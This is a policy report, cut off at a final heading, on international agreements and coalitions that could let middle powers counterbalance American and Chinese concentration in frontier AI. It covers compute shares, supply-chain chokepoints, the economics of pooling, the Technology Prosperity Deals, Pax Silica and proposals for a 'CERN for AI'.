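# International technology agreements as models for AI cooperation, and whether coalitions can counterbalance concentrated AI development

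## Who builds frontier AI, and what states can agree about it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most American and the rest Chinese, build these models, and people and governments everywhere else depend on them for access. Politicians and researchers in many of the dependent states now ask whether their countries could improve their position by acting together. Some point to earlier joint ventures in science and industry, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed as a rival to Boeing. Others would rather see these countries ally with the United States, bargain as a bloc, or write common rules.

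Most of the states in question are middle powers, which some authors call "bridge powers". They have significant economic or technical strength but cannot sustain frontier AI development alone. Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea are typical examples.

### How concentrated the field is

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the easiest AI input to count. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in the rest of the world.

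These estimates date from October 2026. A year earlier, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known chip clusters, which covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. The newer figures are based on customs and production records, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China's share fell. China's share is also the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

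Shares by location also don't show who owns the machines. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden, for example, would count as Swedish by location but American by ownership. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between supply chain positions held by a country's firms and those based on production within its territory. Swiss firms hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link establishes government control. The gap between location and ownership is large for compute, because Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

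The use of AI compute is distributed differently from its ownership, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is about 6 million, against a world total that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million. So most AI compute does not go to the leading developers, and in principle a newcomer could rent some of the remainder, though mostly from the same five American companies.

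Investment and model counts show a similar pattern, with one exception. The table uses Stanford HAI's investment data and its count of "notable" models, which are hand-picked for advancing the state of the art or mattering in some other way.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 50 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 30 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 1 |
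| France | $4.4 billion | 1 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 1 |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 5 |

South Korea got five models onto the list with less private money than Britain, France or Canada. Later additions have raised the counts to 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea, according to Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Although the Korean models are on the list, they have not matched the best American and Chinese systems.

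The investment column understates Chinese investment, because state-run "guidance funds" also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That total is still smaller than American private investment in 2025 alone. The column also understates American investment, because it counts funding rounds but not what large companies spend from their own funds. Brookings expects capital spending by the five American cloud companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

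### The supply chain, from machines to applications

A chatbot depends on a long chain of suppliers. Liu and Turobov divide it into 14 layers and 137 elements, and found that a third of the elements appear in none of the 117 government policy documents they reviewed. A much shorter version of the chain is enough to show who holds each part.

Frontier AI depends on the machines that make chips. The most complex of these use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand should exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that buyers were already trying to secure orders for 2030. A coalition that wanted its own chip plants would have to wait for machines along with these buyers.

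Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a few companies design AI chips, and most of them don't manufacture any. Nvidia leads, and its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own. Nearly all the designers use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals) restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

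The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four American chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory, by value, and a similar share of the packaging capacity.

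Finished chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input, because the Gulf states have cheap fuel and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates. But it also finds that most countries depend almost entirely on American companies for cloud computing. Even the very large data centre planned in the United Arab Emirates relies on OpenAI and Nvidia.

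The terms on which a developer releases a model matter a good deal to foreign users. In 2025 developers most often provided access through an interface, where customers send requests to the model on the developer's terms and the developer can cut them off. The next most common route was unrestricted open weights, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's help. A government can stop the next release of such a model, but it cannot easily recall copies already abroad.

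The last stage of the AI supply chain is applications, the products that hospitals, factories and offices use. Competition is broader here than at earlier stages. Brookings thinks middle powers have their best opening in robotics and industrial AI, where American platforms are less entrenched, though China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

Several of these positions are chokepoints, parts of the supply chain with few suppliers that others cannot quickly replace. Companies outside the United States and China, in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, hold important ones. But American law covers some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so a Dutch or Japanese government cannot decide alone what its own firms sell.

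### Why the economics favour pooling

A developer pays to train a model before it has any users, and that cost is the same whether a thousand people or a billion later use it. Each use then requires more computation, called inference, so the cost of inference rises with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues base the economic case for a joint project on this difference.

Let F be the cost of developing a model, c the yearly cost of serving one user, and N the total number of users in all the member states. If k states each develop their own model, together they pay kF + cN. If they develop one model jointly, they pay F + cN and save (k − 1)F. For example, if a model costs $10 billion to develop, ten states would spend $100 billion developing separate models but $10 billion developing one together, or $1 billion each. The cost of serving users would not change, and each state would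 still need to use its own data centres or someone else's.

OpenAI's actual spending supports this split. In 2025 it spent about $8.3 billion on compute for research and development and $8 billion on serving users, according to data reproduced by Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models. F is therefore closer to a laboratory's annual budget than to the price of a single machine, and members of a joint project would have to keep paying it to stay near the frontier. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

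Incumbents also benefit from spreading costs over many users. OpenAI has around a billion users, so its spending on research compute for 2025 is about $8 per user. If a state with 50 million users spent the same total, it would spend about $166 per user, while a coalition with 500 million would spend about $17. Pooling therefore greatly reduces the disadvantage without removing it, but only if the members' citizens and companies use the joint model.

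### Forms of agreement

States that want to share such a bill, or coordinate anything else along the chain, have to choose a form for their agreement, and five forms are common.

| Form | Who is bound | Who pays | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody in law; the signatories make a political promise | Each side funds its own part | Gives notice, or lets the work lapse |
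| Declaration by a group of states | Nobody in law, though signatories may face diplomatic pressure | Each signatory funds its own measures | Announces that it is out, or stops taking part |
| Treaty | Every state that ratifies it | Whoever the text names | Uses the exit clause, or gets the other parties' consent |
| Intergovernmental organisation | Its member states, under a founding treaty | Members, often on a scale tied to national income | Gives notice under the founding treaty and pays what it owes |
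| Jointly owned company | Its shareholders, under company law and their own contract | Shareholders put in capital; lenders and customers supply the rest | Sells its shares, often after offering them to the other owners |

These forms overlap in practice. A document is binding if the parties intend it to be, whatever they call it, so a memorandum can occasionally create legal duties. Forms can also be combined. A treaty can set up an organisation, and governments can own a company through state funds. If a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave without the others' consent only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

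American AI diplomacy has so far relied mainly on light arrangements such as memoranda and declarations. Since September 2025 the United States has signed non-binding bilateral memoranda on technology cooperation with allies, called Technology Prosperity Deals. It also leads Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperates on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals under a declaration. The group had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China chose a membership organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 founders. Kazakhstan joined that organisation and also signed the Pax Silica declaration.

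An agreement can place heavy expectations on its signatories without being a treaty. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The draft tells recipients that signing Pax Silica is a commitment and that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. If it did, signatories would face a demand for exclusivity without a treaty or an agreed procedure for settling disputes.

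The legal form of an agreement to build a joint model matters mainly because of money. Unlike a memorandum, a treaty or a company can bind members to pay their share in later years, but governments take longer to set one up, and even states with deep legal ties find it hard to commit funds. EU members, for example, must agree unanimously to adopt the EU's long-term budget, and changes to its sources of revenue also need national ratification.

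### What it would mean to counterbalance

People who want coalitions to "counterbalance" American and Chinese AI may have different goals in mind. One is to own a rival model, at or near the frontier, that runs on compute the members control. Another is to secure access to models that others build, through contracts, alliances, control of something the supplier needs, or saved copies of open-weight models. Access can fail suddenly, as it did in June 2026, when a US government directive led to a temporary cut-off of Anthropic's best models. A third goal is to shape the rules under which developers build and sell their systems, which depends more on a large market or a persuasive standard than on chips.

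Success in one area does not guarantee success in another. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan would own the models but remain exposed to American decisions about the hardware. By contrast, access to the EU's market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but Brookings dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

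How much any of this is worth depends partly on the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheaper alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the frontier premium. If the gap is small, a state that loses access to the best model can switch to a free one with only a modest loss. If it is large and growing, both access to the best model and the ability to do without it become strategic questions.

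There are four competing views on what middle powers should do. Supporters of an American-led bloc argue that allies will get the best technology, on the safest terms, by tying their supply chains and policies to those of the United States. Supporters of a joint frontier model, including Abecassis and colleagues, argue that middle powers together have enough money, chips and researchers to build one, and will stay dependent until they do. A third group wants these states to use their control of irreplaceable parts of the supply chain to bargain together, and to share open-weight models in case they are cut off. A fourth group thinks states can achieve most by agreeing on rules for AI developers, but its members disagree about whether to begin among democracies or include China from the start.

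## The case for joining an American-led technology bloc

The argument for a bloc rests on specialisation. Neither the United States nor any of its allies can make every part of the AI supply chain alone, but together they control most of it. An ally would therefore do best to concentrate on what it already does well, such as building chipmaking machinery, mining minerals or hosting data centres, and to buy frontier models from American companies. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, calls this "Collaborative Sovereignty". According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), Askal contrasts it with sovereignty "built in isolation".

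### Why import frontier AI

In the essay *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI, cannot build it, and should import it under agreements that their governments negotiate. Leicht, a policy writer, also co-wrote a plan for exporting American AI to allies.

The need comes from competition, where a small difference in quality can decide who wins. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds, and Leicht expects other industries to become as sensitive to small differences between AI systems. Public agencies will face many AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and will need tools as good as the senders'. Security services will face attackers who have stolen a strong model or bypassed its safeguards. Leicht accepts that many tasks may never need the best model, but thinks the chance that some will is too high for a responsible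 government to give up access. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the frontier premium.

Leicht thinks everywhere outside the United States and China is already behind on the capital, energy, chips and talent needed to build AI, and on the revenue that pays for the next model. The most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match the capacity America had a year earlier. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Some Europeans hope for a new method that needs far less compute. Leicht replies that the search for new methods also benefits from scale, and that the leading laboratories have found several without losing their lead.

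Middle powers can support fast followers, developers that reproduce frontier abilities some months later at lower cost. Leicht's main worry is that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be slow to admit that the money is lost, and may push its own agencies and companies to use weaker products to keep the champion in business. Leicht says French civil servants already spend the start of their meetings struggling with a French substitute for Zoom before they give up and phone instead. The essay recommends giving such companies modest support but not protecting them from foreign competitors.

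### Compute-for-access deals

Most countries now get foreign AI by downloading open-weight models, paying for API access, or buying subscriptions. Leicht considers all three unreliable. Open models are usually a generation behind, and nobody guarantees the next release. The other two depend on young companies that still change their prices and products often.

Leicht's alternative is the compute-for-access deal, in which a country hosts data centres for a foreign developer in return for assured use of the developer's models. The host government can offer a site, a grid connection and quick permits. In exchange, it negotiates a supply of AI for its own agencies and guarantees that cover local companies' contracts with the developer. OpenAI already has arrangements of this kind, including a large one in the United Arab Emirates, but Leicht thinks most are too limited to supply a whole economy.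 A fuller version would add data centres run by the big cloud companies and contracts for AI hosted in other countries.

The essay sorts the dangers of relying on imports by severity, because a remedy for a mild one may be useless against a worse one. The mildest is that the supplier raises its prices or withholds its best version. A country can protect itself by staying able to switch suppliers, which means avoiding data-centre contracts that tie a site to one developer and building software that works with several models.

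A more serious danger is a squeeze on supply. The chips that serve foreign customers can also train the developer's next model or serve Americans, so a supplier that runs short may ration its exports. It might also restrict supply to keep prices high, as OPEC does with oil. An importer can't stockpile AI as it can oil, but it can buy from several providers in different places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own territory, so that one shortage doesn't cut off its whole supply. More domestic compute would protect it better but cost more.

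The worst case is a complete cut-off, which Leicht compares to buying energy from Russia. Leicht thinks a cut-off would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business, and so regards it as a last resort. To guard against it fully, a country would have to run its whole economy on its own models and chips, which Leicht thinks would bankrupt it in peacetime. The essay instead suggests secure domestic data centres and matching contracts for national-security work, with a fast follower such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies. The cut-off of June 2026 showed that the danger is less remote than Leicht supposed.

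These remedies are less effective against the more serious dangers. A good contract can protect an importer from a greedy supplier, but it cannot bind the government that controls the supplier's exports. Leicht also acknowledges that Washington has become keener to use technology deals to win concessions on other issues. An importer therefore needs something the United States wants, and supporters of the bloc think this could be data-centre capacity.

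### What allies could bring

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to companies that build AI data centres. Winter-Levy co-wrote both this study and Leicht's export plan, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers estimated the costs, taxes and revenue of a hypothetical 100-megawatt facility over twelve years in ten countries. A facility of that size is large but no longer big enough to train a frontier model. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much they estimate various setbacks would reduce that value.

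| Change to a 100-megawatt US data centre | Loss over its life |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Cooling costs of a hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

Delay costs so much because a facility of this size, once full, earns nearly $200 million a month. A late opening postpones that income, and in the meantime the money already spent on construction earns nothing. Most other differences between countries matter less, since computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost and its price is similar everywhere.

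The estimated time from approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. At the model's rate, the 18-month gap between Germany and the United States is worth around $800 million per facility. A government can narrow such a gap with little public money by approving sites in advance or removing speculative projects from the queue for grid connections. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against energy subsidies and long tax holidays, because a data centre that gets power will be profitable anyway.

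The rankings are fragile, however. The Emirates lead the United States by only 3.5%, while a 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to a facility's value, so errors in forecasting demand could matter more than most differences between countries. The main estimates also leave out the war between the United States and Iran, although Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. When the researchers modelled a long war by adding a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs, the Emirates fell from first place to sixth. The researchers trust the broad pattern more than any single figure.

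The United States has its own reasons to share the work. American power grids are short of capacity, and many foreign customers must by law have their data processed in their own countries. Voters are also turning against data centres. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell 2026) notes that San Francisco and Oakland both paused new ones in October 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose network of democracies to share the work, with Canada supplying hydroelectric power, Australia solar power and minerals, northern Europe cool sites, and Japan, Germany and South Korea manufacturing skill. Haydn Belfield has proposed a tighter arrangement, a joint AI project led by the United States.

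A government that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and set rules for the data inside. It also bargains more easily with a company that has already sunk money into its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country or group some of OPEC's leverage, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But the chips still come from abroad, and so do the updates that keep a model competitive. The financial model shows where companies would like to build, but not whether they would promise the host anything in return. The agreements that the United States has signed are better evidence of that.

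### The Technology Prosperity Deals

Technology Prosperity Deals are the closest thing to Leicht's framework agreements. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, counts four, with Britain in September 2025, Japan and South Korea in October 2025, and Sweden in May 2026. The White House's science and technology office signs each one as a non-binding memorandum. In all four, the two countries promise to speed up AI innovation, bring their regulation closer together, cooperate on standards, and promote exports of the American "full stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. Other terms vary, and Sweden's deal, for instance, covers undersea cables in the Arctic.

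The table lists the main promises to Japan and South Korea, as summarised in the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*.

| Subject | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI exports | Coordinate American and Japanese exports | Coordinate American and Korean exports |
| AI standards | Refocus joint work by the two national AI institutes on measurement and standards | The same |
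| Regulation | Align approaches | Align approaches, reduce burdens on technology companies and online platforms, and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data |
| Security | Strengthen technology protections, research security and medical supply chains | The same, with more enforcement of technology protections |
| Research | Space, 6G networks and fusion energy, including work at Japan's fusion facilities | Space and 6G networks, plus talks on AI education |

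Neither list guarantees a supply of American AI or specifies a price or a sum of money. The most specific commercial promise, on platforms and data hosting in South Korea, would mostly help American companies that want to operate there. Japan and South Korea may still gain from joint exports and research, but the deals do not protect them from any of the three dangers that Leicht describes.

Leicht thought the British deal came closest to the right model, and regretted that it had stalled. The deal was written to take effect alongside progress on a separate US-UK trade agreement, so it stopped when the trade talks went badly. Munga, who was still citing the pause in June 2026, sees it as showing a weakness of high-level political promises, which disputes unrelated to technology can derail. Britain is one of America's closest allies and was the first to sign, so other partners can hardly expect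 better treatment.

The deals' results are harder to see than a pause. Each deal typically sets up working groups under ministers, and Munga accepts that the memorandum only identifies areas for cooperation. Some critics call the deals window dressing for commercial transactions that companies were already negotiating. Munga thinks this may be true in richer markets, but that in Africa a government agreement could open up business that companies could not secure on their own.

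Munga applies this idea to Kenya. No African country had signed a deal by June 2026, but Kenya has a national AI strategy, a lively technology industry and offices of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. Its technology minister had announced AI talks with the United States covering finance, data centres, electricity and training. Munga's proposed deal would have seven parts: infrastructure, regulation, skills and research, commercial diplomacy, finance, a regional strategy, and visas and exchanges.

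Kenya could easily sign a similar memorandum, but carrying it out would be harder. Kenya lacks the capital and infrastructure that Japan or Sweden can take for granted, and American technology is often too expensive for African buyers. The agreement would depend on American export-credit and development-finance agencies, which a memorandum does not oblige to lend. Munga also wants the two sides to keep the agreement separate from their other disputes, and warns that Kenya wants help with development, not a role in Washington's contest with Beijing. The British pause suggests that keeping a deal separate would be difficult, as does Munga's second example, from Africa, where a US health agreement with Zambia stalled after the United States linked the aid to minerals.

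### Pax Silica

Pax Silica brings its partners into one group, unlike the Technology Prosperity Deals, which the United States makes with one partner at a time. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 to reduce dependence on vulnerable supply chains, especially China's. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. By May the group had fourteen members.

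Ten more joined around a Washington summit in late June, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. They were five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), the EU and three of its members (the Netherlands, Greece and Germany), and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24, although ITIF counted 25 by August. A separate statement on AI opportunity, which requires less of its signatories, had attracted 35 countries.

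The European Commission presented joining the bloc and building at home as complementary. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it said the partnership would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty" and pointed out that it had just proposed a new law to strengthen Europe's own chip supply.

Several members are not democracies, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Helberg sees this mix as an achievement. He says in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) that Israel and Qatar, which are hostile to each other, signed the same document because "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".

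Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a bloc that gives democracies a clear lead in AI, which they hope will let elected governments shape the technology and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They call Pax Silica a good first step. A bloc that admits any useful supplier may make chips and minerals more secure, but it gives democracies no particular say over how AI develops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf states but not rely on them, because those states have ties to China, are interested in AI surveillance and face a risk of attack. The Gulf countries also generate only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

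Pax Silica's funding is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private and sovereign investors would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet, checked American spending records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) and could not establish that the government had spent any of the money. The full sum would equal only 2.5% of the lifetime value of one 100-megawatt data centre. Private investors would have to provide nearly all the capital, and they can already invest without a declaration.

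The projects are at an early stage too. At the June summit Helberg presented Pax Pass, a system to speed AI-related goods through ports and customs, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in American funding. In August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same system under the name Silicon Highway. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and move trusted cargo through faster. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner. Helberg also announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds "few tangible outcomes" so far, though it considers Pax Pass and the school worthwhile.

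The largest physical project, an industrial hub that the Philippines has agreed to develop at New Clark City, has met strong resistance. The site is about two hours from Manila and covers an area the size of some 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the hub and that tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents fear shortages of water and electricity and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Supporters of the compute coalition hope that spreading data centres across many countries will soften local opposition, but the Philippine protests suggest that the new host countries will see some opposition too.

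On 15 November 2026 the United States, the six other founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) explains that the declaration covers sensitive technology, including the know-how and materials behind it, that could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also covers infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems.

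The signatories propose five working groups on innovation-friendly policy, AI in major industries, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial and shipping hubs, and the security of AI itself. They also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules against theft and unwanted transfers of technology, which would be the most demanding part for an ally that sells chips or machinery to China. Beijing is already hostile, and the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". An ally could start losing Chinese orders as soon as it tightens its rules, while its gains depend on working groups that do not yet have a budget.

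## The case for middle powers building a frontier model together

Members of an American-led bloc would still depend on American suppliers, and the agreements signed so far do not oblige those suppliers to keep selling. The rival proposal is for middle powers to build their own frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made the fullest argument for this proposal in November 2025.

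### Dependency or weakness

According to this argument, a state without its own frontier AI will be either dependent or weak. If it adopts American or Chinese systems widely, it becomes dependent. The supplier's government could copy sensitive data, hold back the best versions or cut off service, and the developer's values would shape every product built on the model. Dependence is a greater concern in public services, because citizens cannot opt out of the tax office the way a company can change supplier. If the state limits its use of foreign AI, it becomes weak, because its industry, science and armed forces fall behind those of states that use AI freely. The gap could grow faster once AI helps to develop better AI.

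Abecassis and colleagues find fault with each option open to a single state. Buying access to closed models costs little at first, but the seller can withdraw it. National champions give a government partial control, but each country has to pay for its own infrastructure, and none of these companies has caught up with the leading developers.

Open-weight models, which users keep even if a supplier cuts them off, are a more serious alternative. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can restrict their use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military applications. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous. The economics of AI favour a few large winners, and the sums investors are committing suggest they expect the leaders' advantage to last. Finally, following the leader gets more expensive over time. The leader's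 revenue pays for its next model, while the follower's whole economy works with weaker tools and its government keeps subsidising efforts to catch up.

A possible drop in open releases is the most worrying of these problems, because a saved copy of an existing model does not improve. The licensing problem does not arise with models released without restrictions, and large investments are evidence only of what investors expect. Abecassis and colleagues are also inconsistent about how far open models lag behind closed ones. In one place they put the lag at more than six months, and in another they say that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain abilities after three months. If the lag stayed at three months, few governments would need a joint model.

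They rate the options for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost in a table, and the joint partnership gets the best mark on all three. This compares the actual record of the alternatives with the hoped-for results of a project that does not exist. They adapted the table from one by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) in *Airbus for AI*, a proposal linked to the Public AI Network. Tan and colleagues gave multinational research consortia a failing mark for competitiveness.

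### What pooling would add

Members would share the cost of developing the model but run their own copies, so each could keep its citizens' data within its borders. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter and more cautious version of the argument, calls success "not guaranteed" but "plausible".

Abecassis and colleagues would start with public supercomputers and the EU's planned large data centres, linking some of them to share the training. They acknowledge that nearly all the chips would be American. The partnership would therefore depend on Washington for chips instead of models. That is still an improvement, because a data centre keeps running after an export ban, while a developer can switch off a hosted model the same day.

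The partnership would invest in methods that need less scale rather than try to match American spending. It would also invest in reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than raw ability. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, later training and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work.

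Pooling data would help less than pooling compute, since most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to label and correct examples, and members could share that cost. Some companies might also contribute private data in return for early access to the model.

To support their case on talent, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Their sample was the 100 most-cited people using the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

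The 87 includes anyone who comes from or works in a country outside the United States and China, so a Canadian who has spent twenty years at Google in California counts. Abecassis and colleagues don't separate the two groups, so the 87 could include many people who already work in the partnership's countries or very few. It also covers countries that might never join. The count therefore doesn't support the shorter version's statement that these nations "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers.

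Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. They build up over a career, so they favour older academics, and the leading companies publish little about their methods. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers rely on trade secrets. Leicht thinks a joint project would need about 3,000 technical staff, and that most should be former employees of frontier laboratories, who would bring unpublished techniques with them. He warns that this route is closing as laboratories share less information internally.

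The count is a generous upper limit on how many famous researchers have some tie to a country outside the two leaders. It doesn't show how many would move, or for what pay. A survey of people who have recently trained frontier models would be better evidence. Abecassis and colleagues also point to Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled because it had too few leading researchers. That supports their view that talent matters, but it is discouraging for a new public body that would have to recruit from the same pool.

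### The many meanings of "CERN for AI"

Supporters of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", but they do not all want the same thing. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. According to a summary posted in the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, it found four main meanings:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
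- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to make Europe competitive in compute
- a joint project to build frontier models.

The summary's author wrote it with the AI model Claude, so its wording may differ from the catalogue's. Other proposals vary in a similar way. Chatham House describes a proposal for an international research coalition in the spirit of CERN, at a time when no single global institution coordinates work on safer AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for frontier training runs and an international agency that would supervise the release of its models. Brundage's project and the single facility would include today's leaders, whereas Abecassis and colleagues want to compete with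 them. People who support a "CERN for AI" therefore may not support building a rival model.

The EU has used the label in yet another sense. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a partnership to develop advanced AI that would be "akin to" CERN. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that scientists welcomed it. One of them, Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, found it consistent with the advisers' earlier call for a "distributed institute for AI".

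The Commission has since applied the description to the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and to AI for Science, which is mostly a set of calls for research grants. Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They attribute CERN's success to a treaty, independence from industry and individual governments, a governing body with a scientist and an official from each member, stable long-term funding, one main site, and researchers who later take their knowledge home. Neither initiative has a treaty or a single site. Hoos and Irgens have campaigned for a different institution, and Hoos also signed the plan by Abecassis and colleagues, but they accurately describe the gap between these initiatives and CERN.

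Other critics worry less about whether a project follows the CERN model than about whether it is ambitious enough. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants the EU's RAISE scheme for AI in science to have a central base with its own research teams and concentrated compute. Leicht complains that the Commission repeatedly weakens good ideas, including the Gigafactories.

### Four designs for a joint developer

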